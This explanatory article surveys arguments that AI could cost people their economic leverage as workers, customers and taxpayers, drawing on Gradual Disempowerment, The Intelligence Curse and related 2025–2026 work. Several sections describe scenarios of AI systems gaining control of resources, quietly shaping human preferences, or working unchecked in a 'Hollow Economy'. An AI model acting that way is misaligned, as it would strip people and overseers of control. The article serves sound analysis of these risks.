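# Economic disenfranchisement and the loss of human relevance in an AI-driven economy

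## How wages, spending and taxes tie an economy to people

Most people have some influence over what an economy produces, and for whom, because they work in it, buy from it and pay taxes out of what they earn. Economic disenfranchisement is the loss of the earning, spending and bargaining power that gives them this influence. Some fear that if artificial intelligence (AI) came to do the work, people would lose that power and the economy would stop supplying what they want.

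Much of the literature uses a broader term, disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose control of the economy, culture and the state, and counts humanity as disempowered once it is "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Economic disenfranchisement is the economic part of this process. This could happen without any AI system turning on its makers. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes AI systems that follow human directions throughout, while competition pushes firms and governments to hand them more and more control.

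Economic disenfranchisement differs from poverty and unemployment. A retired teacher on a good state pension is not poor and still chooses what to buy, but she can no longer strike, and her income depends on the legislature. A fruit picker may be poor but have bargaining power for a few weeks at harvest time, because the crop will rot if he stops work. A generous government could in principle keep a whole population comfortable but jobless and without any power over the people or systems that provide for it. That would be close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, which they distinguish from absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot meet basic needs.

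### Workers, customers and citizens

A firm that needs lorry drivers has to offer terms they will accept. Drivers who dislike the offer can work elsewhere or strike. This gives them leverage, the ability to make a firm or a government give way by withholding work, taxes, votes or cooperation. Their leverage depends on what the employer stands to lose. If an AI system could drive the lorries for $200 a day, no strike could push a driver's daily pay much above $200. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to weaken for this reason. They also note that some people refuse to work in industries they consider harmful, which makes it harder for firms in those industries to find staff. A firm that could run on AI workers would escape this pressure.

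People have influence as customers through their purchasing power. Markets respond to what people can pay for, not what they need, so a hungry person with no money doesn't add to a bakery's orders. Boycotts and ethical shopping are deliberate uses of purchasing power. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on everyday purchases, which guide firms towards what people want even though shoppers don't intend this.

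Only some of the money for those purchases comes from work. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's monthly release *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026) attributes most of that month's rise in personal income to pay, government social benefits and income from assets. Income from assets is what people get for owning capital, meaning productive assets other than labour, such as factories, data centres, land and shares in firms. Social benefits are transfers, which are money or services that a government gives without asking for work in return. A state pension is a transfer, and a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be one too.

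People who lose their wages soon spend less, because households save little. Americans saved 4.1% of their after-tax income in October 2026, according to the BEA, and spent most of the rest on goods and services. Gulf Times' *Robust consumer spending, AI-related investment power US economy in third quarter* (2026) linked strong consumer spending to low layoffs and moderate hiring. It also noted that wage gains had at times lagged inflation and that households were drawing on their savings. Savings can replace wages for a while, but they can do so for a lifetime only if they are large enough to live on, and anyone with that much saved already owns capital.

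People's influence over their government depends partly on the same ties. States have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this reliance helped make states more responsive. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. It also needs routine cooperation, since it cannot supervise every taxpayer, and even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police. A citizen who pays no tax has the same vote as one who pays a great deal, so people who lost their wages would not automatically lose their say in elections. It is much harder to tell how much influence their votes would have once the government got its money and soldiers from elsewhere.

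### One cup of coffee

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to illustrate how wages, spending and taxes are connected. Suppose a hospital nurse buys a $5 cup on her way home. She has the $5 because the hospital needed her shift and paid her for it, and the government has already taken income tax out of her pay. Her money becomes revenue for the café, which uses it to pay the barista, the rent, the espresso machine, and a supply chain that includes the roaster, the haulier and the farmer. The owner keeps what is left. The government collects any sales tax on the cup, as well as income tax on the barista's wages and the owner's profit. The barista then spends her wages, perhaps on a visit to a clinic, which helps to pay a nurse.

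The people who grow, ship and pour the nurse's coffee don't have to care whether she gets it. They act mostly from self-interest, as Kulveit and colleagues observe. If enough customers ask for oat milk, the café stocks it. The result looks helpful to consumers because they have money, and they have money mainly because they can do useful work.

If machines take the jobs one at a time, starting with the barista's, little changes for the nurse at first, and her coffee may get cheaper. The barista's share of the $5 goes to whoever owns the machine. Once machines also replace the roaster, the haulier and the farmhand, nearly the whole $5 goes to owners, but the nurse can still buy coffee with her wage. If the hospital replaces her too, she needs money from assets she owns or from a transfer to remain a customer. Without either, she can no longer buy coffee, and if enough people are in her position,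 the café has to rely on its remaining customers or close. The tax office also loses what it collected from her and the barista, and has to raise that money from the owners or go without it.

A transfer therefore restores the spending tie but not the others. The nurse can buy coffee again, but she cannot threaten to stop working, and her purchasing power now depends on a government decision rather than an employer's need for her.

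### The two shares

Kulveit and colleagues report that pay for labour comes to about 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Consumer spending comes to about 70% of GDP. They take these figures as a sign that the modern economy consists mainly of humans producing for other humans.

The 60% is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to pay for work; most of the rest is the capital share. Kulveit and colleagues call it "remarkably stable" for over a century, but the series behind the number goes back only to 1950. That series, *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, comes from FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It starts at 62.8%, peaks at 64.9% in 1970 and falls to its lowest point, 56.8%, in 2023, the last year covered. About 60% is a fair round number for those decades,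 but "remarkably stable" overstates how steady the share has been. A narrower measure, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), also fell, to 53.0% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since that series began in 1947.

Consumer spending's share of GDP has moved much more. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* puts it at 74% in 1929, 48.4% in 1944, close to 60% through most of the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, and 67.9% in 2024. BEA (2026) reports that consumers spent $20.96 trillion in 2025, or 68.1% of a GDP of $30.77 trillion. So "around 70%" describes roughly the past quarter of a century, and nothing holds the share there. Nor does a low share by itself mean that the economy needs people less. In 1944 the US government was buying a huge part of the country's output for the war, which pushed consumers' share below half,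 yet workers were in great demand because the factories and the army needed nearly everyone. People mattered less as customers but more as workers and soldiers. The worry about AI is that they would matter less in all these roles at once.

The 60% and 70% can't be added together because they are shares of the same total, measured first as income and then as spending. Every sale is also somebody's income, so statisticians can measure output either by what buyers spend or by what producers earn. BEA publishes both totals, which should match apart from gaps in the data. For the third quarter of 2025, it put GDP at $31.10 trillion and gross domestic income at $30.79 trillion, both at annual rates. In an economy that produces $100 worth of goods and services, households might buy $70 worth, and firms, governments and foreigners the other $30 worth. The same $100 then goes out as income, $60 of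 it to workers and $40 mostly to the owners of capital. The nurse's $5 is part of the $70, and the portion that reaches the barista is also part of the $60.

In the imaginary economy, households spend $10 more than workers earn, so at least that much of their spending has to come from capital income, transfers, savings or debt. The real gap looks wider. Employees' pay came to 50.9% of gross domestic income in 2025, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*. Even if employees had paid no tax and saved nothing, their pay would have covered only about three-quarters of consumer spending. The earnings of the self-employed, which that series leaves out, cover part of the difference. People already cover the rest with money they don't earn from current work. Optimists can fairly point to the millions who live on pensions and dividends, though pessimists will answer that many of those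 pensions are funded by taxes on other people's wages.

### Why earlier machines left people other work

Machines have been taking over jobs for more than two centuries, and there is still plenty of paid work. When a power loom makes cloth cheaper, customers buy more cloth or spend the savings on something else. That spending calls for more production, and since a loom can only weave, firms have to hire people for the other work. A displaced weaver may not get one of these new jobs, but they still go to people. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about technology in general, which they say either made people more efficient or took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic. A calculator did the sum, but someone still had to know which sum to do and what the answer meant.

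AI could break this sequence at its last step. Production would still get cheaper, and somebody would still have the savings to spend. But if an AI system could do both the old job and the new one as well as a person, for less than a person's wage, the firm would have no reason to hire a person for either. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, describe AI as a possible substitute for people across nearly all cognitive work, which would include deciding when to use a calculator. People also need years to train for an occupation, while a firm can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing resources. AI systems might therefore fill the jobs in a new line of work before the first students had qualified for them.

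How far this argument holds depends on how completely AI can replace human workers. A system that could do every desk job would still leave plumbing and much of nursing to people until robots caught up, although displaced office workers would compete for those jobs. The argument is strongest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all economically valuable work that people do. Even then, people may keep some jobs because the machines that could do them are too expensive or are more profitably used elsewhere.

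### Five views and two outcomes

Writers on the subject hold five main views. Some think the economy would drift away from what people want as AI took over the work and then more and more of the decisions. Others think governments and firms would stop investing in people once they no longer gained from people's skills. A third group argues that markets already exclude those who have nothing to sell, and that AI would exclude many more. Some economists disagree with all three groups and expect that people would still find paid work. Others accept that wages might disappear but argue that people could live on capital income and transfers.

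These views involve two outcomes that are easy to confuse. In the first, most people would lose their influence to a few human owners, who would still decide whether to grow coffee, but the nurse and the barista would have no part in the decision. In the second, all people, including the owners, would lose their influence because AI systems controlled the resources and made the choices. Kulveit and colleagues note that the existing debate often focuses on power concentrating in a small group of humans, and they ask readers to also consider that much of it might pass to AI systems at the expense of humans in general. The two outcomes need different evidence. A falling labour share, for instance, means that a larger part of income is going to owners, but it does not show whether those owners will keep making the decisions.

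## The view that the economy would drift away from what people want

Kulveit and colleagues build their case on the point that the people who grow, ship and pour a nurse's coffee don't have to care about her. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well mostly because they could not run without human work and thought. If AI removed that need, the economy could keep growing while supplying less and less of what people want, even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. They released their paper in January 2025 and published a shorter version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

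### Six claims

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems now give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees that this will last. (Observation.)
2. People keep these systems on course partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems rely on human work and thought. (Observation, plus an interpretation of history.)
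3. If the systems came to rely less on people, both kinds of influence would weaken, and the results could drift away from what people want. (Prediction.)
4. Some of these systems already reward results that are bad for people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. (Observation, then prediction.)
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse. (Observation about the present, prediction about AI.)
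6. If the systems drifted far enough, especially together, people would lose their influence and perhaps even the means to stay alive. (Conclusion, and a prediction.)

Not everyone accepts the starting point, that civilisation is still organised around human flourishing. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* asks how anyone has measured this, and suggests that it may have stopped being true before AI arrived. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), supports the argument but thinks that today's systems often serve people terribly, and that people get by because there is so much surplus to waste. This doesn't weaken the argument much, because even if things aren't good now, they could still get a great deal worse.

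Online video, for example, rewards producers for bad results. In an 80,000 Hours interview published in January 2026, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, described viewers who regret the time they spend on short clips and producers who know they are making clickbait. A producer who switches to long educational films loses viewers. Giving each producer an obedient AI assistant would not solve this, because each producer would still need the views.

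The claim about reliance on people is much harder to check. Economies clearly need workers, and many people clearly live well, but it takes an argument to show that people live well because economies need them. Kulveit and colleagues write that this kind of influence is easy to overlook "because we have never seen its absence". For the same reason, nobody has been able to test what happens without it.

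### Four pressures to replace people

The claims leave open whether economies will come to need people less. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to, because of competition between firms, the ease of copying AI, lighter rules for AI than for employees, and falling investment in skills that people expect machines to take over.

Suppose two insurers use AI to assess claims. One has an employee approve every decision, which takes a day, and the other lets the AI system pay out within a minute. If the faster insurer makes no more mistakes than its rival, it can charge less and pay sooner, and the rival has to drop the human check or lose customers. Neither insurer needs to prefer machines to people for this to happen. Duvenaud expects that hospitals will one day consider it irresponsible to put a human surgeon in charge of an operation, much like letting a child do it.

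Firms might give important work to AI systems they don't trust, argues David Krueger, another co-author, in *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* (early 2026). He compares AI to the film policeman whose bosses think him a loose cannon but keep him on because he is the best they have. Markets would reward trustworthy AI if it cost nothing extra, he says, but trustworthy AI is currently impossible to build. A firm might therefore accept the risk of a bad decision, particularly if others would suffer most of the harm.

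Being able to copy AI systems easily matters most when demand jumps. An insurer that needed a thousand more claims handlers for six weeks after a hurricane could start a thousand more copies of an AI system, given enough computing power, and switch them off afterwards.

Taxes and regulations can favour AI even where it is no better at the job. If a clerk and an AI system would each do a year's work for $50,000, but the employer also owes a 10% payroll tax on the clerk's wage, the clerk costs $55,000, which is $5,000 more than the AI system. Minimum wages, safety standards and limits on working hours also apply only to the clerk. Legislators could remove this pressure more easily than the other three. Mowshowitz notes that they currently make it worse by taxing income from human work heavily.

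The last pressure can begin before AI is good enough to do the job. A student who expects AI to do most accounting by the time she qualifies will train for something else, and an accounting firm that expects the same will cut its trainee posts. Ten years later there are fewer experienced accountants, so even a firm that would rather hire people has to turn to AI. Acting on the forecast has helped bring about the shift to AI, whether or not the forecast was right at the start.

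All this assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted. The assumption is easier to defend now because AI has improved so quickly since Kulveit and colleagues published, but a war or a chip shortage could still delay the replacement of workers for years.

### Richer people with a smaller say

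Relative disempowerment, in which people live well but control a shrinking share of economic decisions, could be pleasant for a long time. Suppose that people decide how to use $90 of every $100 in an economy and AI systems decide the rest. The economy then grows tenfold, to $1,000, of which people direct $180. They can buy twice as much as before, but their share of the decisions has fallen from 90% to 18%. Firms that once planned around human customers now get most of their orders from elsewhere. (Whether the AI systems' human owners would really let go of the other $820 is in dispute.)

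Duvenaud compares this to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but they mostly had no part in the huge new source of wealth that emerged. By his account, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. The comparison shows that owning nearly everything at the start doesn't guarantee a large share later, and that a class can lose its dominance without starving, though in that case the new wealth still went to other humans.

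*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a related outcome, which it calls a "Hollow Economy". AI agents do more and more work that nobody checks, because each firm gains by deploying them faster than people can verify the results. Measured output rises sharply, but much of it only looks useful, and people lose control over what the agents are doing. This is bleaker than relative disempowerment, since people would not even get the benefits that the output figures suggest. The model also includes forces that could prevent this outcome, and the paper's proposed remedies include shared ways of checking AI's work and properly pricing liability for the harm it causes.

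### A household and a data centre

Kulveit and colleagues argue that absolute disempowerment could happen even in a highly productive economy that ought to be able to feed everyone cheaply. Their reason is that AI systems and people need some of the same resources, above all land, energy and raw materials.

A household with an income of $60,000 might be able to spend $20,000 a year on renting an acre of land. A company that wants the acre for a data centre could make $15,000 a year from it after its other costs, so it won't offer more than that, and the household gets the land. Some years later, the household's income has doubled and it can pay $40,000, but AI has become so much more productive that the company could now make $150,000 a year from the same acre. The company can now outbid the household, which can't afford to stay despite its higher income.

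The same rival bidder would compete with farmers for rented fields, which would push up the price of food, and with anyone who needs electricity for heating. Cheap films, legal advice and medical diagnoses would not make up for this. However, the example holds only if the company's offer grows faster than the household's income and the resource is hard to expand. Firms can build more power stations, and they can put data centres in deserts where few people want to live. Duvenaud therefore expects this stage to come late, after a long period in which goods and services get cheaper and people enjoy what he calls luxury apartments. He expects trouble only once the machine economy has doubled enough times for some basic resource to run short, and he doesn't know which resource that would be.

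A household that owns its acre is in a stronger position, because it can either keep the land or sell it to the company and move. Duvenaud replies that governments already tax land, partly to encourage people to give up space that others could put to better use. If land sells for twenty times its yearly rent, the acre in the example is now worth $3 million. A 1% property tax would be $30,000 a year, a quarter of the household's income.

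He also expects a moral argument against the household. A few dozen people might be living very comfortably on that acre, when the same land and energy could run millions of digital minds that others find more deserving. The rest of society might come to see this as "criminally decadent". His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Earth holds a negligible share of the resources in space, so AI systems could easily leave people a share of it for good. Duvenaud asked who would make that promise. He gave the example of a city next to a forest. A single city government can decide to protect the forest for the sake of its monkeys, but if the city grows house by house without one, somebody will eventually live beside the last trees and want to build an extension. He concludes that stable good outcomes probably need strong global coordination, which also frightens him because a bad global arrangement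 would be hard to escape.

People might also lose basic goods even if nobody outbids them. Jess Whittlestone's *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* highlights a scenario from Kulveit and colleagues in which the economy is so geared to AI's needs that it stops maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that keep people alive. An insulin factory, for example, has to sell enough to cover its fixed costs. If too few patients could pay, it would close, and patients who still had money would lose their supply too.

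### Why politics might not correct the drift

A legislature could respond with a planning law that reserved land for homes and farms, or with a tax on AI profits that it paid out to households. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several such measures themselves, including a progressive tax on revenue from AI. They worry, though, that firms would use their economic position to influence the state that people were relying on to protect theirs.

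Suppose the planning law passes. Data-centre companies now earn much of the country's income, so they can pay for lobbyists and for advertising about the jobs and medical discoveries they say the law is holding back. They win an exemption for one region, earn more from it, and have more to spend on the next campaign. Public opinion can shift along with the law, particularly if people get much of their news and conversation from AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic, political and cultural changes to reinforce one another in this way, so a remedy in one area comes under pressure from the other two.

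Transfers raise a different problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would come to depend on the state while the state came to depend on AI profits instead of its people. Oil states are the usual comparison. Duvenaud thinks politics would also become more frantic. If a basic income were everyone's only income, the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to give your group more, and many citizens might become full-time activists. Governments would then have a reason to reduce their citizens' influence to gain some stability.

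Citizens would have AI advisers too, which could warn them of a bad law and help them organise against it. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons it may not be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as they did before the First World War. And a government might not let the public have AI that was good at organising protests against it.

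Politics won't necessarily fail, because people still have votes and wages, and most governments still need their taxes. People could use that leverage to get protections written into law before they lose it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to pass a tax on AI use now, while they still have a reason to. Mowshowitz also favours taxing AI but doubts it will be simple. He asks how a tax office would separate income that comes from AI from income that doesn't once AI is involved in nearly all work.

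### Needing people and serving them

Needing people is not enough to make a system serve them, though the argument so far has assumed that it tends to. Slavery is a plain counterexample. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on the people they enslaved, yet they grew rich from that labour while denying the workers wages, schooling and control over their own families. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that even abhorrent systems of the past relied on people, and Duvenaud mentions North Korea, whose government could not function without North Koreans.

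The planters' workers lacked the lorry driver's freedom to leave or strike. An enslaved worker who stopped working was beaten or sold. Borretti's *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* describes people's power as the ability to veto the political order by withdrawing a contribution that others need. On this view, the need for workers gives them leverage only where law, custom or sheer numbers let them refuse to work.

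Even without that freedom, the need for labour sets a minimum standard of treatment. A planter had to feed his workforce, and Mowshowitz observes that dictators still have to keep their people alive and fit to work and fight, and have to worry about rebellion if they go too far. If AI did the work and the fighting, a ruler would not need to keep people alive for either purpose, so the worst cases in history may not be the worst possible. This supports the pessimists, but it also weakens their account of the past, because free workers owed their good treatment to their rights as well as their usefulness, and many of those rights could remain after the workers were no longer useful.

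Individuals clearly don't have to be needed as workers for the economy to provide for them. Many countries support people with severe lifelong disabilities who will never do paid work, and they spend money on the dying. But those who receive this help live among workers and voters who care about them and can press for it on their behalf. If nobody's work were needed, there would be no group with economic leverage to speak for the rest.

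A few writers have imagined how a whole population might get by without being economically needed. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, describes a world around the year 2100 in which AI systems do nearly all the work and people live on income from land and companies they still own. For decades before that, AI systems had been smarter than people in some ways and less smart in others, so they had to work with people and became part of the same property system. Nature reserves are a more modest example, since people protect some wild animals that they have no use for.

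How well the economy serves people therefore depends less on whether it needs them than Kulveit and colleagues' argument, in its strongest form, requires. Laws, property and concern for others can protect people who have no economic use. Unlike these protections, being needed gives employers and rulers a reason to serve people even if they don't care about them. People who were no longer needed would have to rely on those in power continuing to honour their rights. Duvenaud's more modest conclusion, that they would be in a very vulnerable position, fits the evidence better. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep some small income for ever.

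### How supporters have developed the argument in 2026

Krueger now summarizes the main argument as "Companies and governments don't intrinsically care about you." They pursue profit, growth or national security, and for now the best way to get these involves people. He concedes that the original paper conflated the idea of gradual disempowerment with the case that it would happen and be catastrophic. He offers ten ways of thinking about disempowerment and is least convinced by the one in which people lose their skills by leaving too much to AI, because he doesn't see how that would have to end in a total loss of power.

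In *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, published in February 2026, Kulveit complains that most models of an economy with AGI still assume that only humans consume, that property rights are secure, and that people's preferences are fairly stable, though AGI might overturn these assumptions. He compares adults among far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old among adults. Parents can change what a child wants by force or trickery, but often they only need to point out consequences or offer something new. If AI could do the same to adults, an economy might go on giving people what they wanted while AI systems increasingly determined what that was, and customer satisfaction surveys would not reveal this influence.

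Kulveit also warns against long chains of assumptions. If an analysis relies on ten debatable assumptions, each with an independent 60% chance of being right, all ten hold in only about 0.6% of cases. Assumptions are rarely independent, but the warning still applies, including to his own side. Whittlestone lists three things that the economic argument needs: AI must become better than people at most cognitive tasks, firms must actually automate most valuable work, and people must fail to keep high-level control. If each has an independent 60% chance, the chance of all three is about 22%. That is far from certain, but it would be alarming for an outcome this serious.

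Two other papers address the beginning and end of this process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas co-wrote with others, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still employed to do it. A fall in employment would then be a late warning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that disempowerment would be permanent only if people lost both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. People routinely delegate decisions and stay in charge because they can change the instructions or dismiss whoever carries them out.

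Sceptics who share the general concern have asked who would end up with the power. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either need AI systems that don't do what people want or end with a few humans in control.

Co-authors Duvenaud and Krueger differ in emphasis on what to do. Duvenaud describes a race between two trends, in which people's influence declines while the ability to reach and enforce global agreements improves, and he hopes the agreements come first. Krueger told the journalist Leighton Woodhouse, for *The Slow Way*, that the world is not on track to solve the problem and that "we just need to stop".

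## The view that governments and firms would stop investing in people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, makes a different argument that could also start from Krueger's remark that companies and governments don't intrinsically care about people. It argues that governments and firms invest in people because doing so is profitable, and would stop once AI brought in the money instead. Drago and Laine worry about ministers and executives who get what they want from AI that does exactly what they ask, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about an economy that drifts although nobody wants it to. The essays are therefore mainly about most people losing influence to a few humans, though they mention human extinction as the worst case.

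### Laine's essay on capital

Rudolf Laine set out half of the argument in *Capital, AGI, and human ambition*, published on 28 December 2024. Drago's essay *The Intelligence Curse*, which later grew into the series, named the idea and compared AI to oil.

Laine begins by arguing that money is bad at buying talent. An investor with $100 million can order a factory, but she may not recognise a brilliant engineer. Such engineers are also rare, and the one she finds may prefer his own project to her salary. Investors therefore pay a great deal for a stake in a start-up with only a handful of people. If AI could do the engineer's job, she could run as many copies of the best AI engineer as her computing budget allowed. Money would buy results more easily, and people without money would lose their main way of getting it.

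Laine thinks people who owned capital when this happened would keep their advantage permanently. Their descendants might trace their standing to an uncle who worked at OpenAI, much as a feudal family might trace its own to an ancestor who fought at Bosworth. The English landowners in Duvenaud's comparison lost their lead to entrepreneurs, but Laine doesn't expect newcomers to overtake the rich again, because the rich could buy better ideas than any newcomer had. His argument gives a good reason to think outsiders couldn't join the rich, but a weaker reason to think today's owners would stay rich, since they could still lose their fortunes to one another.

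### Two reasons to look after people

Drago and Laine think that powerful actors (states, companies and other large organisations) have two reasons to look after ordinary people. People bring in money, as workers or taxpayers, and they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or rebelling. Neither reason requires kindness. For example, Silicon Valley technology companies have done their engineers' laundry, which earns the company nothing directly, because it makes engineers a little less likely to leave for a competitor.

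AI that could do the work would remove the first reason. Drago and Laine imagine a system that does a junior analyst's job better than the analyst for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. They expect most firms to cut staff gradually. Firms would first hire fewer graduates, then use a recession or a bad quarter to lay people off, and AI would replace junior staff before managers. An employer who kept staff out of kindness would lose business to a rival.

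On this view, governments would invest in whatever provides their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine expect that share to rise as AI companies grow and income tax shrinks. They compare the result to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing its people's work. Such states often neglect their people, as Equatorial Guinea has, though Norway and Oman are exceptions. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when ordinary governments' accounts start to look like an oil state's. That would show that a government no longer depended on its people's work, but not that it had stopped spending on them.

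The second reason could then weaken too. People without wages have little money for political campaigns. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an earlier forum post with much the same argument, also points out that "you can't withdraw labour no one wants". Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance to spot nearly every serious threat to a government, and cheap autonomous drones to make an armed uprising hopeless. They argue that even if a dictator bought off a revolt with welfare payments, he could return to repression later because his incentives would not have changed.

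### Who would fund the school?

Suppose a government is deciding whether to fund a town's school. Each pupil costs it $150,000 over thirteen years. A pupil who finishes school will earn $60,000 a year on average, against $30,000 for one who never went, and the government collects 30% of the difference in tax. That is $9,000 a year, or $360,000 over a forty-year career. Because the taxes arrive years after the spending, the comparison must include interest. At 3% a year above inflation, the schooling has cost about $180,000 by the time the pupil leaves, and her extra taxes are worth about $208,000 at that date, so the government would have reason to fund the school for the tax revenue alone.

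If AI does the work that these pupils would have done, those who finish school and those who never attend both earn nothing. Schooling then adds no tax revenue, and the government gets back none of the money it spends on it. The government may still have plenty of money from taxing AI companies. But if it spent the same $150,000 on a power line to a data centre, it might collect an extra $15,000 a year in tax from the data centre's owner. The minister would then have a financial reason to choose the power line over the school.

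The financial case would fail long before wages reached zero. With the same interest rate, the school only breaks even if each pupil later pays about $7,800 a year in extra tax. If the amount schooling adds to a pupil's wage fell by about 13%, the school would become a bad investment, even while nearly everyone might still have a job. But few governments fund schools purely as investments. Parents vote, ministers have children, and most people think a child should learn to read whatever she goes on to earn. Without the financial case, the school's funding would depend on reasons like these.

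*The Intelligence Curse* argues that nobody would have an incentive to fund schools, even though parents may well want human teachers. Many people expect that preference to preserve teaching jobs, but it can do so only if somebody pays the teachers. If the state stopped paying them, parents would have to, and those who had lived on wages would no longer have the money. The same applies to human baristas, tennis coaches and anything else people buy with what is left over from their pay.

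Some human teachers would probably remain, because rich owners could still hire them for their own children and parents with a basic income could pool their money to hire one. But Drago and Laine argue that a preference for human service can't replace the income that pays for it.

### Production without ordinary customers

Firms that replaced their workers would still need customers. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests they could sell to governments, rich individuals and one another. Café chains would close as their customers lost their wages, while landlords and energy companies would do better than ever. The economy would produce whatever the remaining buyers wanted. A state might want territory, a billionaire might want a colony on Mars, and all these buyers would want to protect their position.

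The forum post imagines 10,000 people who own all the advanced AI and robots and trade only with one another. One might own mines, another farms and another a rocket company. The rocket company buys metal from the mines and food for its owner from the farms, and sells launches to both. Output may be enormous, but none of the money is paid as wages, so a nurse gets none of it to spend on a $5 coffee.

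Everyone else could in principle go on trading among themselves, with human teachers and human baristas, much as they do today. They would be poorer than the owners but not necessarily poorer than they are now. The competition for land and energy that Kulveit and colleagues describe could ruin them. The claim that an economy could bypass most people is therefore easier to defend than the claim that those people would starve, because the second claim also requires the owners to take resources that the others need.

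This argument assumes that the owners of AI stay in control. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* commented that the scenario is implausible because it seems to need AI that can do every job yet isn't dangerous. Drago and Laine say only that humans would probably keep control "at least for a while".

### Carvalho's tail risk

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho reached similar conclusions in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), three months before the series appeared. He explores what he calls a tail risk, an outcome that may be unlikely but is bad enough to plan for. In his scenario, democratic institutions break down because the rich no longer need anyone else.

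Carvalho starts from the history of the vote and the welfare state. European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared riots and strikes, which endangered them personally and stopped their factories. They also wanted healthy, educated workers. AI could do the work and help suppress the unrest. Carvalho cites research which found that local governments in China responded to protests by buying facial-recognition technology, and that the purchases quelled unrest. This is evidence that AI can strengthen a government against its people, but China was already an autocracy, so we can infer little from it about whether a democracy would become one.

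Carvalho doubts that conscience would hold the rich back. Even a feudal lord lived among the steward, butler and blacksmith who kept his estate running, and he had obligations to them. An owner with robots for servants could live entirely apart from other people and stop thinking of them as fellow citizens. This part of the argument is conjecture. People do give money to strangers on other continents, though rarely enough to support them.

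His most original example is a family that owns a car factory. It sells cars and uses the profits to buy food and clothes and to pay cooks and gardeners, and the government taxes nearly every step. Suppose the family converts the factory to make robots, which cook, clean, and grow food and cotton on the family's land. The family lives as well as before but sells nothing and hires nobody, so the government has no transactions to tax. GDP also falls, because it mostly counts things that people sell.

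Few families could do this, because robots need advanced chips. Carvalho notes that a single Taiwanese company makes 92% of the world's most advanced processors, with equipment that only one Dutch firm supplies. A more realistic version, which he also mentions, is a group of rich families who trade only with each other. In either version, a government that wanted to fund schools might not have the money, whereas Drago and Laine expect a government that is rich from taxing AI companies and can afford schools but has no financial reason to fund them.

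His proposed remedies are mostly about power. He wants competition authorities to consider how much of the economy a person or company controls, as well as what customers pay. He would choose some legislators by lot, as courts choose juries, so that a few wealthy interests could not capture them all. He also wants democracies outside the United States to build their own AI, because otherwise they would lose income tax as jobs disappeared and struggle to tax the American companies whose AI had replaced the workers.

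### Votes and moral commitments

People who lost their jobs could still vote. Governments already spend heavily on retired people, most of whom will never work again, partly because they turn out to vote. Laine also gives three reasons why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries: the liberal ideas of the Enlightenment, greater wealth and better technology, and the incentives that he expects AI to reverse. AI would add to the wealth, and he doesn't claim to know how it would affect the ideas.

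*The Intelligence Curse* grants that culture and institutions are strong forces, but holds that incentives shape societies in the long run. Bronze weapons, for instance, were so scarce that only a small warrior elite had them, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to equip armies of ordinary men, and power spread out again. Examples like this show that technology can change who holds power, but not that it always outweighs culture and institutions. A shift that takes centuries also leaves people a lot of time to respond, though Drago and Laine think AI would bring change much faster.

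They also expect competition between states to put generous ones at a disadvantage. Suppose two countries have the same income from AI and can each reinvest it at a 10% return. The first pays out 40% of the income to its citizens and reinvests the rest, so its income grows by 6% a year. The second pays out 10% and grows by 9%. After 25 years the second country has twice the income of the first, and might use it to build a stronger army. But the first country's income has also grown more than fourfold, and it would have to stop paying its citizens only if its rival's lead put it in real danger.

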